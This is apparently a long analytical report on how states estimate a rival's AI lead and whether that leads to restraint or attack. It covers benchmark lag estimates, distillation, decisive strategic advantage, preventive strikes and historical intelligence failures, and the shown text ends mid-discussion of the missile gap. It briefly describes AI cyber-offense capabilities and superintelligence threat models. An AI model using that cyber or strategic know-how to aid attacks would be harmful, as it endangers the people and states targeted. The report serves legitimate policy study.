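# How states judge a rival's lead in AI, and whether that leads to restraint or attack

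## What it means to trail in AI, and why a state might fear it

A state trails in artificial intelligence (AI) when a rival can do more with the technology than it can, or when its own officials believe that a rival can. Analysts usually measure the rival's lead in months, counting back to when the leader's systems performed as well as the follower's do now. The United States and China are the two most advanced countries in AI, and in late 2026 the United States is ahead on most of analysts' measures. If the Chinese government came to see the American lead as a danger, it could live with the lead, try to close it, bargain over it, or sabotage or openly attack the American AI effort. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, sabotage or attack would carry some risk of nuclear war.

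### Four kinds of lead

A country can be ahead in one part of AI and behind in another. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, describes five separate races: to develop the most advanced AI, to turn it into military power, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the world market for it, and to avoid a large-scale disaster. For a state worried about its security, the most important comparisons are in models, military use, economic adoption, and the computing power all three depend on.

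A lead in models means one country's developers have built better AI systems than the other's. Leading developers include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, and Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup DeepSeek in China. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from late 2026, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a state-owned newspaper, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent. Both figures could be right, since one measures time and the other measures test results, but they give very different impressions of the gap. Analysts also disagree about where the gap is heading. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that the lag could reach nine months because of export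 controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, instead compares breadth, with three American frontier companies against dozens of strong Chinese developers.

The American lead is much wider in computing power, meaning the advanced chips, housed in data centers, that train and run AI models. 80,000 Hours puts this lead at roughly 16 to 1. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that this helps little while China lacks the chips to use it. Despite the large American advantage in chips, the lead in models is only half a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes much of the difference to Chinese developers copying methods that American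 ones have already proven. Without that help, they would be about 13 to 14 months behind.

Military use of AI is harder to compare because armed forces do not publish test scores. An army gains nothing from a better model until it buys the model, connects it to weapons or intelligence systems, and trains people to rely on it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) advises the American military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and mission command, which is the practice of leaving decisions to subordinate commanders. Most of that depends on organization, and a country with slightly worse models could plausibly do it better.

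Adoption gives a mixed picture too. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, as 80,000 Hours reports, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. But most Chinese developers release their best systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so revenue understates how widely people use these models. Neither sales nor user numbers show how much factories, hospitals or ministries gain from AI. Jackson compares the development of advanced AI to a sprint and its adoption to a marathon that starts where the sprint ends. On this view, a country that develops advanced AI later could still come out ahead if it handles accidents and disruption better. A government that takes this view has less reason to panic about trailing by several months.

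People often mix up these comparisons. Qian finds that Americans who believe China is catching up tend to cite its engineers, electricity, data or commercial success, most of which have little bearing on who has the best models.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

A lag of six months in chatbots would not normally frighten a nuclear power. The fear comes from what AI might become.

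Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Some writers instead compare it with the most competent humans, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) do in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The paper also notes that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical, is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, known as AI R&D automation. Each generation would then help build the next, and progress might speed up sharply, which some researchers call an "intelligence explosion". A small early lead could then grow into a large one.

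The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition: advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds a condition about time, requiring that the state be able to get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. This standard is very demanding. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted. A lead that would let a country win a war against a major power at heavy cost would also fall short.

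Bostrom and others have argued that the first state to reach superintelligence could gain an advantage of this kind. The best-known recent version of the argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough during a fast intelligence explosion. He does not think nuclear weapons would protect the loser, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms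 of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that any such advantage is possible, but they argue that the belief alone could be dangerous. A lagging state would most fear what they call "trampling", in which the leader uses its advantage to threaten the lagging state's survival. A government that took this seriously might risk nuclear escalation to stop it.

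Private companies, not the government, build the leading American models, but that may do little to reassure a rival. The Pentagon has already given contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

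### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state launches a pre-emptive attack because its rival's own attack seems imminent, as when it bombs airfields while enemy bombers are taking on fuel. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and an example is bombing a reactor that will take years to finish. People judge the two differently, because few dispute that a state may strike first when the enemy has already decided on war, whereas a preventive war is a war of choice. A state considering a preventive attack can also usually wait, gather more evidence and try something else.

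Writers on AI often blur pre-emption and prevention. Mateusz warns that China might launch a "pre-emptive" strike if it expected the United States to be close to a decisive advantage, but no American attack is under way in that scenario, so the strike would be preventive. Aschenbrenner writes of "preemptively" destroying a rival's nuclear deterrent, by which he means a disarming strike by the leader. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to AGI, uses the word to mean deploying AGI before the other side does, which involves no violence. When people discuss a "pre-emptive" attack by a lagging state on data centers or laboratories, they are nearly always describing a preventive one. Such an attack would be pre-emptive only if the leader seemed about to use its AI to attack.

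Either the leading or the trailing state could have a motive for preventive attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers attacks to stop a rival from obtaining AGI, as well as attacks by a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one. Force can also be covert, as in sabotage, which is hidden or deniable damage to a rival's AI effort. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance.

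### The security dilemma

A state that arms because it feels unsafe can frighten its neighbors even if it means them no harm. The neighbors cannot tell whether the weapons are for defense or attack, so they arm in response, and all the states involved may end up less secure than before. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

AI is prone to this cycle because the same data center can serve medical research one month and the design of cyberweapons the next, and an outside observer may see no difference. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may reach opposite views of who is stronger. Talk of a race can also start the cycle. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program to develop AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build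 the atomic bomb, and presented it as part of a race with China. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it might feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model two states that each choose whether to race or to pause. The best choice depends on how far ahead one state is and how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Under some of these conditions, both states would rather pause together than race together, yet both race because each fears that if it pauses, the other will keep racing and win. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, a state does better to pause even if its rival continues. This threshold is different for the leader and the follower.

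### From evidence to a decision

A government that trails has to answer a series of questions before it can decide how to respond:

1. What evidence does it have about the rival's AI, and how much of that evidence does it trust?
2. How large is the lead, and in what?
3. What could the rival do with a lead of that size?
4. What does the rival intend to do with it?
5. Given all this, should it wait, catch up, bargain, sabotage or strike?

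Each answer depends on the ones before it, so a reassuring early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that a state unaware that superintelligence might bring a decisive military advantage would not have that motive to race for it. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival of the United States may doubt: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use it to trample others. Any of these doubts makes a preventive attack less attractive. Beliefs about the technology also seem to affect what people recommend. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a series of exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would favor whoever got it first called for a more aggressive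 response. They were playing through a scenario and did not have to bear the consequences, so the exercises are better evidence of how people argue about the question than of what a cabinet would do.

An invented case shows how much room there is for disagreement. Arland and Besk are nuclear-armed states that trail the same leader. Their intelligence services have the same satellite pictures of an enormous new data center, the same public test results that put the leader's models eight months ahead, and the same leaked memo in which an engineer claims AI now does most of his company's research.

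They could disagree about the evidence itself, with Besk believing the memo and Arland suspecting that somebody planted it. If both believe it, Arland may still put the lead at eight months, based on the tests, while Besk puts it at 14 because it assumes that the company is keeping a better model to itself. If they agree on 14 months, they may disagree about what the leader could do with that lead, since Arland expects its submarines to stay hidden and Besk has only a few missiles on land. If both think their missiles are vulnerable, Arland may remember decades of peaceful trade with the leader, while Besk remembers a border war that the leader's ally won. And if both expect the worst, Arland may wait because its spies have a good chance of stealing the new models, while Besk, which has no such spies, starts to plan an attack on the data center.

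Moderate differences between two states' estimates can produce a large difference in the danger they see. Suppose Arland sees a 60 percent chance that the leader will gain a commanding lead, a 30 percent chance that such a lead would be decisive, and a 30 percent chance that the leader would then use it to destroy Arland's independence. Multiplying these gives a danger of about 5 percent. If Besk has the same evidence but puts the figures at 80, 60 and 60 percent, its danger is about 29 percent, more than five times as great. Even then, before deciding whether to attack, Besk would have to compare that danger with the chance that bombing a nuclear-armed state would lead to Besk's own destruction.

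## Estimating how far ahead a rival is

Arland and Besk had the same evidence and could still disagree about how far ahead the leader was. Published estimates of the American lead over China also varied in 2026, from just over one month to about ten, although most drew on the same few dozen models. Much of the spread comes from which tests people choose and how they convert scores into months.

### What each kind of evidence measures

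Public benchmarks are the easiest evidence to get. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as answering chemistry questions or fixing bugs in a program, with a rule for scoring the results. Analysts can run the same benchmark on every model. But because the questions are on the internet, a company may train its model on them by accident or tune it to do well on them. Benchmarks also stop separating strong models once they all get nearly everything right.

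CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the apparent gap between two models can depend on the test. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government. It compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview scored 93 percent. PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

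An evaluator that runs its own tests does not have to trust the developer's choice of questions or settings, and open-weight models make this easy. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. American models are harder for an outsider to test because the public versions block many requests for help with hacking. CAISI had access to versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. A Chinese analyst with an ordinary account would not have that access and could easily mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

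Counts of chips and data-center power measure how much a country could train and how many copies of a model it could run at once. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, but not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers. The counts also go out of date quickly, because the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Analysts also can't infer much about the quality of a particular model from chip counts. Epoch's estimates imply that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as the Beijing company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot's model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points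 of it on Epoch's index.

Papers and technical reports describe methods, and sometimes a model's size and training data. Chinese developers of open-weight models disclose more of this than the leading American companies do. Moonshot announced that its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the size of Mythos is only rumored. Papers come out after the work they describe, though, and a company can leave out its best ideas. Job advertisements come earlier and show what a laboratory hopes to build, but not whether it succeeded.

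Revenue depends on price, trust and access to markets as well as quality. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. Yet it also describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as capable of many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic that money.

Espionage can reveal what other sources can't, such as test scores for a model that a laboratory has never announced. Outside analysts see almost none of this intelligence. A government that does see it still has to decide whether the source is honest and how old the information is.

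### Current estimates

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts all models on one scale. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

Epoch calculates its figure for open-weight models differently. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that model. The open-weight and Chinese categories differ slightly, since OpenAI and Google release some open models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed. The difference has mattered little in practice. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the people who run the WeirdML coding test, gives nearly the same results for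 the period since mid-2024 when it includes only Chinese open models. It measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score until an open one does.

CAISI borrows a method from school testing, called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

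p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each field, and then rescales θ so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) scored China's DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. In July, CAISI (2026) published a similar comparison for GLM-5.2.

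The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has so far published this comparison only for cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 separate hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and on an attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI puts more weight on the separate tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

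*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), both by independent analysts, start from the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking that also combines several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has the newest estimate, from October 16, which covers cyber skills.

| Source | Date | What it compares with the American or closed frontier | Lag in months |
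|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, Epoch index | 4 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch index (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four fields | about 6 |
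| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

### Why the estimates differ

A model can match its rivals at one skill and be far behind at another. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's seven-week-old Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with software tools) and none tested cyber skills. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. It also did poorly in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network, against 28.5 for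 the best American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which is running code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models managed this with 20 of the flaws on average.

*How far behind are open models* finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. It suggests that their developers may tune them to the public tests or fail to remove the questions from their training data. It also suggests that faulty hosting may lower scores on private tests, since testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret. Faulty outside hosting cannot explain CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI hosted the model itself. The use of private questions probably doesn't fully explain that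 result either. DeepSeek's model also did badly on one of CAISI's public cyber tests, solving 32 percent of the problems against 71 percent for GPT-5.5, so the gap may be easier to see on hard tests.

The evaluators have interests of their own. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and it describes CAISI as part of its own effort to advance American leadership in AI. Chinese companies have reason to report a small gap. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had been out for two months, and Opus 4.8. CAISI guards against suspicion of bias by choosing its benchmarks before it sees the results. Its cyber tests and AISI's separate hacking tasks also both put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6,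 which was released four months earlier. This agreement is useful support for CAISI's finding, though the two institutes work together and are not fully independent.

Analysts disagree about whether the gap is growing. AISI reports that the cyber lag was six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 and had fallen to four to seven months in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch's average for open-weight models rose slightly, from three months to four. Timing could explain some of the disagreement. Chinese laboratories release a major model every few months, and the lag is shortest on release day, so an estimate made then will show a shorter lag than an average over the year. AISI also warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would match the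 large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months uses a different method, but it gives little sign that the cyber gap has kept shrinking.

Most of these scores ignore cost, which matters to a country short of chips. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI puts the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. The real cost may have been different, because AISI did not run DeepSeek's model on DeepSeek's own service. At prices like these, a state with the cheaper model could run many more copies for the same money. But a low price may just mean a low profit margin, and scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 uses more computation to reach an answer than American models do. If so, scores alone understate the American lead.

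### Turning points into months

An index gives the gap in points, and analysts have to convert it into time. They divide the gap by the pace of progress:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Suppose the best score rises by 15 points a year and the leader is 5 points ahead of Besk. Besk is then four months behind. If the pace doubles to 30 points a year, the same gap amounts to two months, but if Besk doesn't notice the change, it will still estimate four months and overstate the lead. If the pace instead falls to 7.5 points a year and Besk still assumes 15, it will understate the lead, estimating four months when the gap is actually eight.

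The pace of progress has changed this much before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress became 90 percent faster in April 2024. If the new pace was 15 points a year, a 5-point gap meant a lead of four months, but an analyst still using the old pace would have estimated more than seven. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, but automating AI research could change the pace again. A change is hard to spot early because the best score rises only when a new model comes out.

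A follower's lag in months can also stay the same while its gap in capability grows. If the follower stays four months behind as the pace of progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the gap grows from 5 points to 10. A government told only the lag in months would conclude that the gap had not changed.

Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag also depends on when it counts them as having caught up. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, but Epoch reports a lag of four months. Its rule favors the follower. Epoch repeatedly redraws its benchmark results at random to see how much the scores could vary, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the redraws. When Epoch instead requires the best estimate of the open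 model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Both rules are reasonable, but a minister who saw only one of the figures would not know how much it depended on the rule.

A lag in months also doesn't show what the follower can already do. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. That ability is dangerous even if American models had it half a year earlier.

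### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

Nearly every published estimate starts from the day a company released its model, but the company's own staff may have been using it for months. According to company documentation cited by scaling01, Anthropic gave its employees Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, though that version may have differed from the later one. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index, became publicly available on June 9. Someone who counted only public models would have dated this level of capability three and a half months too late.

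Outsiders have little evidence of what a model can do while a laboratory holds it back. Epoch AI collected about 15 cyber benchmarks for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* to check Anthropic's claims, and agreed that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building working attacks. That check was possible because scores existed. Epoch's table from May lists AI Co-Mathematician, which Google DeepMind had not released, without an index score.

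Analysts usually measure a lag backward from the follower's current level, so Mythos Preview hardly affects most published figures. Kimi K3 scores between two American models from early 2026, which puts it about five months behind whether or not Anthropic has something better. A government worried about Mythos itself would want to know when China will have a model as good. Extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 expects that in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The 11-month figure is roughly twice the five-month lag, but it is less certain because it assumes that the trend will hold.

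In July, scaling01 also guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained their next models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty about their cyber and weapons-related abilities. Both companies began releasing those models in early September, which fits the guess, but nobody outside the companies knows when training ended. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, and Washington has the same difficulty detecting them. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, so American officials could compare a model that the public could not use with the best released Chinese ones. Beijing could not test it and would need spies or leaks to make the same comparison.

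### Copying through distillation

A follower can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers and train on the grades. Neither approach requires the stronger model's parameters, so an ordinary paid account may be enough. Anthropic has repeatedly said it traced such copying to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much of their progress comes from it.

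On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, even though their developers have fewer chips. Distillation could explain that, but scaling01 lists other possibilities. Copying methods known to work is easier than discovering them, the index tests skills that developers can readily train for, and the two fastest-improving Chinese companies may have been lucky. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

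Distillation may also produce uneven models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor cyber results. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests in their public models, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. A Chinese model trained this way could match American ones on everyday coding but still be well behind on the skills that worry a defense ministry most.

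Distillation matters much more for forecasting China's progress than for judging its current models. A copied skill is as useful as an original one, so distillation does not make those models less capable than their scores on good tests suggest. But a developer that depends on copying needs continued access to better models. If American companies kept their strongest systems private, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the two countries' released models could look nearly equal while the real gap grew.

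## How estimates of a rival's lead go wrong

Even if Arland and Besk agreed on every test score, their officials would still have to decide what the scores meant. Governments have badly misjudged earlier technologies, and in several cases historians can now compare the estimate with what the rival had.

### How beliefs filter evidence

Much of the research on these mistakes builds on *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He argues that decision-makers fit new information into theories they already hold, so they tend to see what they expect. The effect is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. He cites a psychology experiment in which people viewed playing cards, some with the colors reversed, such as red spades. They took longer to recognize the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once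 they had correctly identified one odd card, they spotted others much faster.

Jervis doesn't think this habit is necessarily irrational. No theory explains every fact, and officials have to allow for the chance that a rival is trying to deceive them. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but he fitted each Nazi action into his existing view just as Neville Chamberlain did. Still, Jervis thinks officials more often cling to a view for too long than give it up too soon. This is especially likely when contrary evidence arrives piece by piece, because they can explain away each piece much more easily than they could dismiss all the evidence at once.

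Officials can also misread a lack of evidence. Jervis later studied why American analysts failed to foresee the Iranian revolution of 1979. Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs* recounts that the analysts expected the Shah to respond forcefully to revolutionary protests. When he didn't, they concluded that the protesters weren't very powerful.

Jervis also expects officials to see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because some agencies consider suspicion their job. Officials overestimate how well a rival coordinates its actions, because they see its decisions but not the arguments behind them. American model launches, export controls and Pentagon contracts come from different people with different aims, but an outsider could easily take them for parts of one plan. A government that means no harm often assumes that others know this, so it mistakes their fear for aggression.

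He supports these claims with historical examples and laboratory experiments, not a systematic count of cases, so his evidence doesn't show how often each mistake happens. He also concedes that a bias toward suspicion may be worth keeping, because trusting an aggressor could do more harm than a needless arms race, even if that mistake is less likely.

### Leaders and intelligence services look for different signs

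Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), examined how governments judge an adversary's intentions. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to study Britain's view of Nazi Germany and the American view of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. According to one theory she tested, governments infer intentions from the size of the adversary's forces. According to another, they look at actions that require sacrifice, such as invading a country or withdrawing from one, because a bluffing state would be unlikely to take them.

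Neither theory explained the whole record. Political leaders relied on their own expectations and on vivid personal experience, especially meetings with the other side. Carter felt he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at a summit in June 1979. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he took it as a betrayal and decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, already held that view, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was mainly defensive. Reagan came to see the Soviet Union as less expansionist after four summits with Mikhail Gorbachev. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet concessions as Reagan but did not change his mind.

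Intelligence services counted weapons because they knew how to, and inferred a rival's intentions from the totals. In April 1938 the British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war began in September 1939. Yarhi-Milo also found that American analysts reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then using those estimates to judge Soviet intentions.

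If the same pattern holds for AI, an intelligence service will probably count chips and data centers and treat their growth as a sign of hostility, while the head of government trusts an impression from a summit. But all three of Yarhi-Milo's cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, because the records of other governments were too thin. Her findings may not apply to how Beijing judges its rivals. She also studied which signs people relied on, not whether their conclusions were correct.

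### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany could drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no access to intelligence about the German program and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. The worry was reasonable at the time. According to HistoryNet, German physicists had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. The Germans had also quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for one type of reactor, after an Allied attack.

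The Germans concluded before 1943 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the Nuclear Museum, and they never set up an industrial program. British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that conclusion. He wrote in early 1944 that he could not safely rule out a German bomb until someone had explained away every sign of one.

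In November 1944 the Allied scientific mission Alsos captured German research papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes a later statement by the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, calling the papers irrefutable proof that Germany had no atomic weapons. He was less certain at the time, and General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, seems to have kept some doubt until the following spring.

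Compton's warning also served his own interests, since he wanted more money and urgency for the American program. Groves argued, more convincingly, that a German bomb would be so terrible that even a small chance of one justified continuing. But this reasoning meant that almost no evidence short of Germany's defeat could have changed his mind.

The Germans made the opposite mistake and assumed that, because they had found the bomb too difficult, nobody else would manage it soon either. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of the project's secrecy was meant to hide Allied progress from Germany. To the extent that the secrecy worked, it also kept the Germans from discovering their error.

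### The first Soviet bomb

After World War II, American analysts estimated how long the US nuclear monopoly would last. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, an official text reproduced by Atomic Archive, gives mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest date remotely possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, about ten months before that earliest date.

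The analysts had badly underestimated how much the Soviet Union could learn from spying. According to *JOE-1* (2009), a history of how the United States detected the test, they still did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Soviet scientists had the American plutonium bomb design and copied it. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, the secret-police chief Lavrenti Beria telephoned an observer who had also attended American tests and asked whether the explosion looked like the American ones.

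Many officials also doubted that Soviet industry could build an atomic bomb. Groves predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it, according to War on the Rocks. Some evidence seemed to support these doubts. American analysts had learned that the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the project's slow progress in the summer of 1947.

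The CIA did not always know what to look for. In 1951 it was still tracking Soviet heavy water production, unaware that the Soviets had chosen a reactor that used graphite instead, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

Some of the failure was bureaucratic. On September 3, an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test. Yet on September 20, three days before Truman announced the test, the CIA's estimates office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The National Security Archive attributes this to the office's lack of contact with scientific intelligence. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that the office had cut itself off from almost the entire defense and foreign policy establishment.

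The surprise helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 report that called for massive American military spending. The Soviets had kept their project secret partly to avoid provoking such a buildup. After Truman revealed the test, they tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The rocket was a version of its new intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and many Americans came to fear that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. American intelligence forecasts supported that fear for the next three years.

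| Date of American estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA) or 200 (Air Force) by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers already in place |
| Actual number in 1961, from later evidence | about 4 |

The 1958 figure was an estimate of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, not how many Soviet leaders had ordered. They had decided to build very few of the first missiles, which were huge, expensive and slow to prepare for launch, and to wait for better ones. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

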